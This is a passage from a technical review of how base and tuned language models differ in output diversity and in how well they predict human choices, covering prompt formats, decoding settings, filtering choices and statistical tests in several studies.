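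They use a beam search instead. In their experiments, the search keeps 20 partial texts. At each step it extends them with the tokens that the decoder allows and keeps the 20 most likely results. It then adds up the exact probabilities of the finished texts that meet the rule. This total is a guaranteed lower bound, because the search can miss valid texts but never counts invalid ones. The search takes about as much computation as 20 draws. In one example from *The Great Gatsby*, with a true value near 0.01, the bound reached 89% of the estimate from 10,000 draws.

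The search works well there because a memorised passage has a high probability at nearly every token. For a 50-token continuation to reach a total probability of 0.001, the geometric mean of its token probabilities must be about 0.87. An ordinary answer may have many wordings, each unlikely, and the search will drop most of them.

This is a particular problem when comparing siblings, because a base model is likely to spread its probability over more wordings than a tuned one. If the search finds 0.30 for the base model and 0.60 for the tuned model, the base model could still have the larger total. To rule this out, a researcher would also need an upper bound for the base model. One version of the algorithm gives one, but Cooper and colleagues found it too loose to be very useful.

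## Human decisions in games: separating the model from the prompt format

Researchers usually prompt a base model with plain text and its tuned sibling through a chat template, so a difference between their answers may come from the format. The random-integer comparison did not rule this out. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested whether a base model or its tuned sibling better predicts what people do in economic games. They used 120 pairs of open models from 23 families and ran both models of each pair in both formats.

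### Reading a decision from one token

The main data are 10,050 decisions that people made while playing against language models.

| Game | What the person decides | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a proposed split of a sum that may lose value each round | 1,788 |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy a product recommended by a seller who profits from every sale | 3,180 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price, reject it or deal with someone else | 1,182 |
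| Repeated matrix games | Which of two moves to make in each of ten rounds, for instance to cooperate or defect | 3,900 |

For each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave the model the rules and the history of the game, then an unfinished data entry that breaks off exactly where the decision belongs. One forward pass gives the probability of every possible next token. They keep only the tokens that stand for a permitted decision and rescale them:

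p(accept) = P(accept) / Σ P(d), summed over the permitted decisions d

The denominator is the valid mass from the earlier sections, and p(accept) is one entry in the answer distribution. The calculation involves no sampling, so temperature and top-p can't affect the result.

A model's score is the Pearson correlation between its p(accept) and people's decisions, coded as 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal. The base model wins a comparison if its correlation is higher than its sibling's. Each pair allows up to four comparisons, one per kind of game, for 480 in all.

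Correlation shows whether the model's probabilities rise and fall with people's choices, but it doesn't measure their level or spread. Suppose people accept three offers 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, and a model gives them 90%, 93% and 96%. The correlation is perfect, but the model's average TV from the human distributions is 0.43. A higher correlation for the base model therefore means that its probabilities track people's choices better. It doesn't show that the base model's distribution is broader or that its proportions are closer to the human ones.

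### Two models in two formats

The design has four cells:

| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | usual format | control |
| Tuned model | control | usual format |

If S(model, format) is a model's score in one cell, the usual comparison splits into two parts:

S(base, plain) − S(tuned, chat) = [S(base, plain) − S(tuned, plain)] + [S(tuned, plain) − S(tuned, chat)]

Only the model changes in the first bracket, and only the format changes in the second. The same difference can also be split using the base model in the chat template as the intermediate step. If the two splits give different values for the effect of changing the model, the template affects one sibling more than the other.

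Shapira and colleagues report these results for the four kinds of game together:

| Comparison | Base wins for each tuned win | Share won by the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Each model in its usual format | 9.7 (213 to 22) | 91% |
| Both in plain text | 5.0 | 83% |
| Both in the tuned model's chat template | 5.3 | 84% |

The result has the same direction under both controls. The base model still wins about five out of six comparisons in a template it was never trained on, so the different formats can't fully explain its advantage.

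The win ratio is only about half as large in the controls, but this doesn't mean that format accounts for half of the effect. The split above applies to scores, while the ratio counts wins, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.40. The share of wins is about 7 percentage points lower in the controls. Average correlations for all four cells would allow a proper split, but the paper gives only the win ratios for the two controls.

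### Which comparisons the filters keep

The analysis excludes a pair of models from a game if either model puts less than 80% of its probability, on average, on the permitted decisions, or if both models' correlations are below 0.3. Only 235 of the 480 possible comparisons remain in the usual formats.

The filters cannot have kept the same comparisons in every condition. For the plain-text control, Shapira and colleagues report the ratio of 5.0 to 1 with a p-value below 10⁻³⁴ but no counts. At that ratio, a p-value that small requires at least about 310 comparisons, which is at least 75 more than in the main result. Some of the additional comparisons may come from the persuasion game. Most of the tuned Gemma models put almost no probability on a permitted decision in that game when given their chat template, so they fail the mass filter, but they may well pass it in plain text.

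The choice of filter has a large effect even when the models and prompts stay the same. These are the results in the usual formats:

| Filters applied | Base wins | Tuned wins | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 380 | 100 | 3.8 |
| Mass only | 284 | 50 | 5.7 |
| Correlation only | 241 | 27 | 8.9 |
| Both | 213 | 22 | 9.7 |

The base model leads in every condition, but the win ratio varies from 3.8 to 9.7. The fall from 9.7 to about 5 in the controls might come from the format, from the change in which comparisons passed the mass filter, or from both. A researcher could separate these effects by keeping only the comparisons that pass the filter in all four cells and recounting the wins in each condition. Readers can't do this recount because the published results for individual pairs cover only the usual formats.

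The correlation filter is harder to defend than the mass filter. A low mass makes p(accept) unreliable whichever model is ahead, whereas the correlation filter selects comparisons by the same scores that decide the winner. In the persuasion game, adding the correlation filter to the mass filter removes 13 of the tuned model's 17 wins but only 3 of the base model's 35.

The plain-text condition also relies on a structured prompt. Shapira and colleagues tried 14 wordings of the prompt on bargaining and negotiation. In the ten that gave enough usable pairs, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. Two of the other four replaced the unfinished data entry with a simpler ending, such as "Answer: ", and the probability on permitted decisions fell from about 90% to below 10%. The base models' good results therefore depend on ending the prompt where a decision is almost the only natural continuation.

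### Where the tuned models predict better

The result reverses on two other datasets. One has about 93,000 human decisions in 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, and tuned models win by 57 to 14. The other has 1,001 choices between two lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 against an 80% chance of $7, and tuned models win by 62 to 28. A similar reversal appears within the longer games. Tuned models win the first round of bargaining by 61 to 32, but base models win by 82 to 4 from the second round onwards. Tuned models also lead in the first round of negotiation, by 39 to 33, and of persuasion, by 30 to 23, but chance could easily produce leads that small.

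The pair Llama-3.1-8B, which also appeared in the random-integer studies, has most of this pattern:

| Dataset | Base: correlation with people | Tuned: correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| Persuasion | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Negotiation | 0.35 | −0.02 |
| Repeated matrix games | 0.41 | −0.15 |
| One-shot matrix games | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Lotteries | 0.19 | 0.67 |

This pair contributes three base wins to the main count. Its persuasion result doesn't count, because neither model reaches 0.3.

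Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning moves a model towards normative behaviour, meaning what people ought to do or would approve of. People are close to these norms in simple, isolated choices, but over several rounds they retaliate, bluff and build reputations, which a model of approved behaviour does not capture. As evidence, the researchers compare human choices and the models with each one-shot game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. Human choices correlate with the equilibrium at 0.62, tuned models at 0.41 on average and base models at 0.28.

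The reversals weaken the rival explanation that the chat template or the tuning simply damaged the models' ability to predict people. If that were true, the tuned models should do badly on the lotteries too. However, the paper reports no format controls for the lotteries or the one-shot games, so the size of the tuned models' lead there may also depend on the format.

In the paper's list of results by pair, no model's correlation with people exceeds 0.16 on the one-shot games. If the 0.3 threshold applied here as it did elsewhere, no pair would have passed, so a reader can't reproduce the count of 57 to 14 from the list. The lotteries are better evidence for a reversal because their correlations are much higher, up to 0.82.

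### How the pairs were formed

Shapira and colleagues only paired models that the same organisation had released on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A shared provider doesn't guarantee that two models are siblings. Most of the 120 entries look like true pairs, but at least four are doubtful. In three of them, the base is a version of CodeLlama specialised for Python, while the partner is CodeLlama-Instruct, which Meta made from the general CodeLlama. In the fourth, SeaLLM-7B-v2 is listed as the base of SeaLLM-7B-v2.5.

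Removing these four pairs makes little difference. Based on the published correlations and filters, they account for five base wins and no tuned wins, which leaves 208 base wins to 22 tuned wins.

"Aligned", the paper's word for the tuned models, usually means SFT combined with RLHF or DPO, so the results don't isolate preference tuning.

Some models also appear in more than one pair. Qwen3-4B-Base and Mistral-7B-v0.1 each have two tuned partners, and each of the three CodeLlama-Instruct models has two bases. These are still genuine pairs, but the overlap affects how much evidence each one adds.

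### Testing across related pairs

Shapira and colleagues use two tests. The binomial test treats each comparison as a coin toss and asks how often a fair coin would give at least 213 heads in 235 tosses:

p = Σ C(235, k) / 2²³⁵, summed over k from 213 to 235

Here C(235, k) is the number of ways to choose k comparisons out of 235. The result is below 10⁻⁴⁰.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size of each difference. Suppose the base model's lead in four comparisons is 0.30, 0.10, −0.05 and 0.02. Ranked from smallest to largest by absolute value, these differences have ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1. The ranks of the base model's three wins add up to 8. If each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, 3 of the 16 possible combinations of signs would give a total of 8 or more, so p = 3/16, or 0.19. The binomial test counts only the three wins out of four and gives p = 5/16,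 or 0.31.

Both tests assume that the comparisons are independent, but they are not. A developer tends to reuse training data and methods across a model family, so one decision at Alibaba can affect dozens of Qwen models. One pair can also count four times, once for each kind of game. All pairs are also evaluated on the same human decisions, so an oddity in that sample would affect every pair. Addressing that last problem requires separate tests across questions.

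If each family supplies m comparisons and any two of them have correlation ρ, a standard formula gives the variance of the overall share as 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent comparisons. The 235 comparisons average about ten per family. Nobody has estimated ρ for these data, but if it were 0.5, the variance would be 5.5 times as large, and the 235 comparisons would give about as much precision as 43 independent ones.

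A simpler and more cautious approach gives each family one vote. Shapira and colleagues list the tallies for the seven largest:

| Family | Share won by the base model | Base wins | Tuned wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 100% | 17 | 0 |
| Gemma | 93% | 28 | 2 |
| Qwen | 85% | 82 | 15 |
| OLMo | 84% | 16 | 3 |
| Falcon | 78% | 21 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 67% | 8 | 4 |
| SmolLM | 63% | 5 | 3 |

These can't be a breakdown of the main result, because they contain 33 wins for the tuned model and the main result has only 22. They must come from a different selection of comparisons, which the paper doesn't explain.

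The base model leads in all seven families. The two-sided sign test from the random-integer study gives this result a p-value of 2 × (½)⁷, or 0.016. This is far weaker evidence than a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁰, but it is the smallest p-value the test can give with seven families, however large the effect.

The other 16 families would add evidence, but less than the paper suggests. It reports a consistent base advantage across all 23 families, but in the published correlations H2O and Seed-Coder favor the tuned model. If the base model leads in the other 21, the two-sided p-value is about 7 × 10⁻⁵. Even this is somewhat too small, because the families aren't fully independent. CodeLlama comes from Llama, and CodeGemma comes from Gemma. The base advantage in longer games is still unlikely to be chance, but the evidence is far weaker than reported.

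Model family matters even more for the lotteries, where it changes whether the base or tuned model does better. By the published correlations, the tuned model does better in all nine usable Gemma pairs, but the base model does better in 19 Qwen pairs and worse in 7, with three ties. The tuned models' overall lead comes entirely from families other than Qwen, so a different selection of families could have reduced or reversed it.

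### Does the chat template itself narrow the output?

The controls in the game study concern how well models predict people. Other researchers have directly tested whether the prompt format makes a model's output less varied.

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested the same five tuned models with two prompt formats, the full chat template and the bare instruction with no markers. For six tasks, such as answering everyday questions and finishing stories, they drew ten responses to each of 512 prompts. They used a model to turn each response into a vector representing its meaning, and measured diversity as the average distance between these vectors. For three open-ended tasks, such as recommending a book, they drew 1,024 responses and computed the entropy of the topics or titles. All draws used a temperature of 1 and top-p of 0.9.

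The bare instruction gave more diverse output in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average distance between endings for the same short story doubled from 0.19 to 0.38. Yun and colleagues describe the entropies as normalised, which would limit them to 1, but some are above 4, so they are usable only for ranking.

They also removed the template in steps for three of the models. Replacing the special tokens with meaningless markers in the same layout increased diversity only a little. Plain-text labels for the user and the assistant still gave clearly less diversity than the bare instruction. The narrowing therefore seems to depend more on the layout of a conversation than on any particular token.

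Some of the extra diversity probably comes from failed responses, though. Yun and colleagues measured diversity across all responses, valid or not, and their tests show that a tuned model does worse without the format it was trained on. After they fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on chat-formatted examples, it solved 39% of a set of school maths problems with the chat template and 24% without it.

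Another version of that model separates the absence of a template from the mismatch with training. They trained it on the same examples without chat formatting, so the bare instruction was its normal prompt:

| Training format | Prompt format | Diversity, explanations | Diversity, short stories | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 0.46 | 0.36 | 39% |
| Chat | Bare | 0.52 | 0.47 | 24% |
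| Bare | Bare | 0.59 | 0.40 | 44% |

For explanations, the model trained without a template is the most diverse of the three, so removing the template does seem to help. For short stories, its diversity is closer to that of the model that used the template throughout, which suggests that much of the gain from the bare prompt there came from the mismatch between training and prompt format. The same caution applies to the cell of the two-by-two design that gives a tuned model plain text, because this removes the template but also gives the model an unfamiliar input format.

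Yun and colleagues included no base models in their diversity tests. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) tested three of the four combinations of model and prompt format, using five pairs of base and tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took 53 story ideas from an online writing forum and, for each idea, the opening words of 50 human-written stories. The models continued each opening for up to 500 tokens, at a temperature of 1 and top-p of 0.95. The base models received a text to complete, while the tuned models received the same text in one condition and a chat prompt in the other.

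One of their measures is the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of completely different texts in a set. It is calculated from the similarity between each pair of texts. Fifty identical stories score 1, and fifty stories with nothing in common score 50. Researchers can define similarity by meaning or by shared sequences of words.

With the same completion prompt, the tuned models' stories were less diverse than the base models' in every pair (p < 0.001). The chat prompt reduced diversity further (p < 0.01), except for Llama 3.1 8B when diversity was measured by shared word sequences. These p-values come from paired t-tests across the 53 story ideas, so they bear on whether the results would hold for other ideas with the same models, not for other model families.

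The second step changes both the template and the wording, so it can't isolate the template's effect. In the chat condition, Peeperkorn and colleagues replaced "The story is as follows:" with the instruction "Write a story". They did not test a base model with the chat template, which would have shown whether the template narrows the output of a model that has not learned to associate it with an assistant's replies. The 50 stories for one idea also have 50 different openings, so they are not repeated draws from one prompt, and part of the measured diversity comes from the people who wrote the openings.

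Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, looked at the effect of the first few words. Their measure, the branching factor, is the effective number of equally likely choices per token:

B = exp(H / N)

H is the entropy of the whole response and N is its length in tokens. The estimates use 50 responses per prompt, sampled at a temperature of 1 and top-p of 0.9. Base models had a branching factor two to five times that of their tuned siblings, and at the start of a response the gap could be as wide as 12 for the base model versus 1.2 for the tuned one. If those values held for five tokens, the base model would have about 250,000 equally likely continuations and the tuned model about 2.5.

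These comparisons gave only the tuned models a chat template, so the differences could come from the tuning, the template, or both. A further experiment kept a base model's weights fixed and changed the text it continued. The base model, Llama-3-70B, wrote most of each response, but whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word instead. Most of these words came near the beginning of the response, and the branching factor fell as they accumulated. Yang and colleagues take this as support for the view that base models already have low-branching continuations, and that tuning leads a model into them through typical opening words such as "Sure".

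The experiment shows that a little text can narrow a base model's later choices, but it doesn't show that tuning does nothing else. Some of the narrowing may also come from the procedure itself, because the tuned model takes over at the steps where the base model is least certain.

Text can also widen the model's choices. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then declined again as the model continued, in both base and tuned models. A prefill can therefore change the distribution it is meant to reveal, so a fair comparison uses the same prefill for both models and checks the result with a second wording.

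## Olmo 3: what it means to give two models the same decoding settings

After matching the prompts, a researcher still has to choose a temperature and a top-p value for each model. Ansari and the game study could use exact probabilities, but studies of longer answers have to sample because nobody can list every possible summary or story. A common approach is to give both models the same settings, as Karouzos and colleagues did with the Olmo 3 family, using a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 throughout. But the same settings can leave a broad distribution almost intact and reduce a narrow one to a single answer, so using the same settings is only one possible meaning of "matched decoding".

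### Thirteen checkpoints and sixteen draws

The study covers 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters. One is the base model. Six come from the Think and Instruct lines, which each have one checkpoint after each of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The other six are the RL-Zero models, which were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Four had different rewards (for maths, code, instruction following and general tasks), and two are later versions of the maths and code models with more training steps.

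The 15 tasks include summarising news, writing code, solving maths problems, writing stories and discussing contested values. Every checkpoint produced 16 responses to each of 7,501 prompts, or about 120,000 in total. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning text from the Think models' responses and measured only the final answers.

Their main measure, semantic diversity, is an average distance between meaning vectors, like the one Yun and colleagues used. If eᵢ is the vector for response i, then

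D = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of responses to the same prompt

Sixteen responses make 120 pairs. D is 0 if all the responses mean the same thing and close to 1 if they are unrelated. D is calculated from both wrong and right responses, so a fall in D may partly reflect fewer errors.

Both models ran at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, the settings that Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 Think* recommends for the tuned model. For the base model, the code example in Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B* uses a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.7, and Karouzos and colleagues treat 1.0 as the recommended temperature.

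### Five answers under the same sampler

Suppose a question has five valid answers, A to E, and each is a single token. The base model's probabilities are 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and the tuned model's are 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the standard formula for the effect of a temperature T:

q_T(a) = q(a)^(1/T) / Σ q(b)^(1/T), summed over every answer b

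At T = 0.6, the exponent is 1.67. The probability of the base model's most likely answer rises from 0.30 to 0.367. Its top four answers total 0.941, just below the 0.95 threshold, so top-p keeps the fifth answer too. The probability of the tuned model's most likely answer rises from 0.90 to 0.989. That exceeds 0.95 on its own, so top-p discards the other four answers.

| | Base, T = 1, no truncation | Tuned, T = 1, no truncation | Base, T = 0.6, top-p 0.95 | Tuned, T = 0.6, top-p 0.95 | Base, T = 1, top-p 0.7 |
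|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.300 | 0.900 | 0.367 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.040 | 0.271 | 0 | 0.333 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.030 | 0.187 | 0 | 0.267 |
| D | 0.150 | 0.020 | 0.116 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.059 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers that can appear | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Equally likely answers | 4.7 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Different answers expected in 16 draws | 4.7 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

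A researcher who took 16 draws at the shared settings would conclude that the tuned model can give only one answer. At temperature 1 without truncation, the same number of draws would usually produce two or three. Both settings contribute to the loss. With a top-p of 0.95 at temperature 1, the tuned model could still give three answers. With a temperature of 0.6 and no top-p, it could give all five, though four would be very rare.

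The TV between the two models rises only from 0.60 to 0.63, because the four discarded answers already had little probability. The sampler therefore affects a count of different answers far more than it affects TV.

### Rerunning the base model

In an appendix, Karouzos and colleagues also sampled the base model at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.7. Its semantic diversity was 11% lower on average under the shared settings than in this run. A lexical measure, which counts unique word sequences, was 18% lower, and the Vendi Score was 10% lower. They conclude that a difference in temperature can't account for the much larger losses after tuning.

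The two runs differ in both temperature and top-p, though, and the two changes have opposite effects on the spread. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 flattens the distribution, while lowering top-p from 0.95 to 0.7 cuts off more of it. In the five-answer example, the base model has a broader spread under its sibling's settings than under its own. The real base model also had a broader spread on one of the news summary tasks, with a D of 0.279 under the shared settings and 0.254 under its own. On a set of short Python problems, its D was much lower under the shared settings, at 0.291 compared with 0.431. The modest average difference therefore doesn't show that temperature alone has a modest effect.

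With the rerun, both models' published results can also be compared at the settings Ai2 gives for each, because the final Think model was already at its recommended settings. On average, Think then has 34% of the base model's semantic diversity, compared with 38% under the shared settings. The shared settings therefore slightly understate the gap, but the conclusion hardly changes.

A larger uncertainty is that Karouzos and colleagues did not rerun any tuned model. In the five-answer example, the sampler affects the tuned model most, removing four of its five answers. We don't know how much of the measured loss would remain if every Olmo 3 checkpoint were sampled at temperature 1 without truncation. Some of it very probably would, since Ansari found narrowing under the same conditions in other model families.

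### Four rules for matching

| Rule | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal nominal settings | How do the outputs differ if the same software runs both models unchanged? | The sampler may cut one distribution much more than the other |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | How do the models' own distributions differ? | Unlikely tokens stay in play, and one bad token can derail a long response |
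| Each model at its recommended settings | What will people who follow the developer's advice see? | The effect of training mixes with the developer's choice of sampler |
| Settings adjusted until both models reach the same quality or valid mass | How much variety does each model offer at the same reliability? | The result depends on the quality measure, and a match may need extreme settings |

Temperature 1 without truncation is the natural choice for studying what preference tuning did to a model, because it samples from the model's distribution without altering it. The other rules suit questions about how to use the models. For instance, someone who wants 16 varied attempts at a maths problem needs to know how varied each model's attempts are at a given accuracy.

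Matching two models on valid mass requires searching for the right temperature. Suppose the base model gives the five answers only 80% of the time, in the same proportions as before, and spreads the other 20% evenly over 20 useless tokens. Its tuned sibling has a valid mass of 0.99. Lowering the base model's temperature to 0.5 squares every probability before rescaling. The squares of the five valid answers add up to 0.144 and those of the useless tokens to 0.002, so valid mass rises to 0.144/0.146, or about 0.99. The base model's breadth falls from 4.7 equally likely answers to 4.0, but it is still much broader than its sibling. If a single useless token had the whole 20%, a temperature of 0.5 would raise valid mass only to 0.78. Reaching 0.99 would then take a temperature of about 0.04, because the useless token is nearly as likely as the best answer. At that temperature the base model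 gives A almost every time and is narrower than its sibling, with 1.1 equally likely answers against 1.6.

Several studies come close to following this rule by trying a range of settings. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, had Llama-2-13b and its chat sibling write reviews of 742 books at every combination of five temperatures and four top-p values. They discarded incoherent reviews, which they identified by how predictable the text was to a language model. This sets a minimum quality for both models but doesn't make their average quality equal. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) describes a test in which models wrote comments on news stories at rising temperatures until a manual check found that the text had become incoherent. The instruction-tuned models had clearly lower semantic entropy than the base models.

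Plotting diversity against quality avoids having to choose a single point at which to match the two models. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) plots models at five temperatures from 0.8 to 1.0 alongside their instruction-tuned versions. One axis is log loss, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, and the other is the error in the model's entropy. Lower temperatures and instruction tuning both reduced entropy and increased log loss. Larger models tended to change more under tuning, but not in every family.

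Researchers shouldn't match the models on the quantity they want to compare, because matching would remove the difference. Two models with equal entropy can also have different distributions. If a model gave the five answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, it would have the same entropy as the base model and a TV of 0.30 from it. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026), a temperature of about 1.9 raised an OLMo model's entropy to that of its training data, but the two distributions still didn't match.

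### Where the diversity went

Under the shared settings, Karouzos and colleagues found these average changes in semantic diversity, in percentage points of the base model's level:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Ai2 made Instruct-SFT by training Think-SFT further, not by starting again from the base model. The two lines are therefore not independent, although the table seems to show them reaching roughly the same result separately, one losing nearly everything at SFT and the other losing much of it at DPO. The list of checkpoints in Ai2's card gives the same base model for both lines and doesn't show this step, so a researcher who relied on it would get the order of training wrong.

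In the order the training actually happened, the Instruct line loses 62 points at Think-SFT, regains 24 at its own SFT stage, then loses 23 at DPO and 5 more in reinforcement learning. The −38 is the sum of the first two changes. It doesn't show what training a base model directly on the Instruct data would do, and nobody has trained such a model. The Instruct models are still tuned siblings of the base, but they and the Think models share a parent that had already lost most of its diversity, so they don't provide two independent measurements of what SFT does.

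This affects Karouzos and colleagues' preferred explanation, that the breadth of the SFT data determines where diversity is lost. Think-SFT was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct-SFT was then trained on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from a wider range of sources. The regained diversity fits this explanation, but as Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge, it could also come from retraining a collapsed model on almost any new data.

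The effect of DPO also depends on how much diversity remained after SFT. DPO removed about a tenth of it in the Think line (4 points) and more than a third in the Instruct line (23 points). The Instruct line therefore lost more diversity even in relative terms, although the two lines used different preference pairs and starting models.

Averages over tasks and models hide large differences. Think-SFT lost between 45% and 80% of the base model's diversity, depending on the task. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the Instruct line lost 39 points at SFT, regained 21 at DPO and then lost 37 in reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models retained an average of 76% on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, but three of them retained between 97% and 100% and the other three between 49% and 56%.

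According to Ai2, the base model's training also included instruction and reasoning data, which made up 6% and 8% of the last 100 billion tokens before long-context training. This data may have already narrowed the model's responses to questions, in which case the table understates the losses relative to a model trained only on ordinary documents.

Lexical diversity often moved in the opposite direction. On the story prompts, the final Think model had lower semantic diversity than the base model (0.20 compared with 0.54) but higher lexical diversity (0.80 compared with 0.23), so it told similar stories in more varied words. The base model's low lexical diversity is partly due to the sampler, since it was 0.36 at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.7, though that is still well below 0.80.

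### Suppressing the reasoning

The Think models reason at length before they answer, so the format of their replies could be narrowing the answers. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues prefilled each Think model's reply with an empty reasoning block, which made it answer at once. These are the average values of D for the final Think model, calculated from their results by task:

| | Base | Think | Think, reasoning suppressed |
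|---|---|---|---|
| Three summarising tasks | 0.361 | 0.115 | 0.237 |
| The other 12 tasks | 0.313 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

On tasks other than summarising, suppressing the reasoning left average diversity unchanged but reduced accuracy, from 93% to 75% on GSM8K and from 88% to 56% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. For these tasks, the results support the view of Karouzos and colleagues that the narrowing is in the model's weights and doesn't depend on the model writing out its reasoning.

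They also write that suppressing reasoning never recovers diversity, but the summarization results contradict this. On Reddit posts, suppression doubled D from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Much of the recovered variety may be bad summaries. A language model judge preferred the Think model's summary to a reference summary 38% of the time with reasoning and 13% without it, compared with 26% for the base model. Summaries have no answer key, so these results can't separate useful variety from failure.

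Karouzos and colleagues point out that an empty reasoning block is also an unfamiliar input for a model that has learned to fill it. The test shows how these weights behave without reasoning, but not how a model trained from the start to answer directly would behave.

### Other settings that have to match

The paper gives the inference software, the number of draws and the length limit, but not the base model's prompt format, the system prompt, the stop rule or the numeric precision. The code is public and may settle these points. A comparison should state all of the following, because each can change the measured spread:

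- The system prompt. Olmo 3 Think has a default message that introduces it as a helpful assistant built by Ai2. A base model normally gets no such message, so a tuned model should also be tried without it.
- The length limit. Ai2 recommends up to 32,768 tokens for Think, yet a short code example on the same page stops after 100, which the model could easily use up before it answers. The scope of the limit matters as well. The tests in *Ambient LLMs* (2026), which also use Olmo 3 Think, apply 32,768 to the prompt and response together, whereas Karouzos and colleagues allow that many tokens for the response alone.
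- The stop rule. A base model may answer correctly and then invent another question. If the software keeps the extra text, two identical answers can look different.
- The number of draws. More draws turn up more different answers, and a quality filter can make the counts unequal. Wu and colleagues drew ten reviews per prompt at each setting, but fewer could remain after filtering.
- The removal of reasoning text. Measuring the reasoning along with the answer would mix two kinds of variety. A reply that reaches the length limit while still reasoning contains no answer and should count against valid mass. Removing the text afterwards also doesn't undo the sampler's effect on it, because temperature and top-p shape every step of the reasoning that leads to the answer.
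- Quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. Ai2 warns that the quantised Olmo 3 is more sensitive to data types. This makes a shared numeric format all the more important.
- The inference software and its defaults. LM Studio's *olmo-3-7b-think*, a preset for running the model on a personal computer, adds a top-k of 50 to the recommended settings, so the sampler considers only the 50 likeliest tokens. Ai2's example for the base model turns top-k off. If a tokeniser has one token for each number from 1 to 100, a top-k of 50 makes at least half of those numbers impossible, however evenly the model spreads its probability. *Ambient LLMs* records the exact versions of both the inference and the evaluation software, which lets other researchers check for such defaults.

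## Choices with a stated target: estimating a distribution from 200 calls

Sampling two models under matched settings gives only a count for each answer, and counts vary by chance. Jang, Kim and Lee used such counts in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, the study in which one model picked 42 in 78% of calls. Their prompts gave a target distribution over a few options, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, and asked for a single draw from it. They repeated each call 200 times and measured the TV distance between the observed frequencies and the target.

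The comparison covered three pairs of models, sampled at a temperature of 1 with no truncation. Averaged over five targets, total variation distance (TV) rose from 0.19 in the base model to 0.34 in the tuned one for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. With a second random seed, it rose from 0.21 to 0.33 for Llama, from 0.16 to 0.45 for Mistral, and from 0.22 to 0.54 for Qwen. Public descriptions of the tuned Mistral model mention SFT but no RLHF, so the increase doesn't seem to require RLHF.

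These are the results by target for two of the pairs. The last column is the average TV that a perfect sampler, one that draws exactly from the target, would get from 200 draws, calculated with a formula derived below.

| Target | Llama, base | Llama, tuned | Mistral, base | Mistral, tuned | Perfect sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal options | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Fair coin | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
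| 70%, 30% | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 40%, 10%, 0%, 10%, 40% | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| 50%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.04 |

The base models are poor samplers too, especially on the two uneven five-way targets. The tuned model did better only for Llama on the 70/30 target, with a TV of 0.02 compared with 0.15 for the base model. That is as good as a perfect sampler, yet the same tuned model gave one side of a fair coin about 91% of the time. It might follow the 70/30 instruction well, or it might give A about 70% of the time whatever the prompt says. Swapping the two percentages would separate these explanations, but Jang and colleagues report no swap for Llama. They did run one on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which gave A in all 200 calls when A was the 70% option and B in all 200 when B was. GPT-4o therefore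 responds to the percentages, but as if the larger one marked the right answer.

### Intervals for the probability of an answer

Suppose a question has K listed answers and a model gives n valid replies, drawn independently. The counts x₁ to x_K then follow a multinomial distribution:

P(x₁, …, x_K) = n! / (x₁! ⋯ x_K!) × q₁^x₁ ⋯ q_K^x_K

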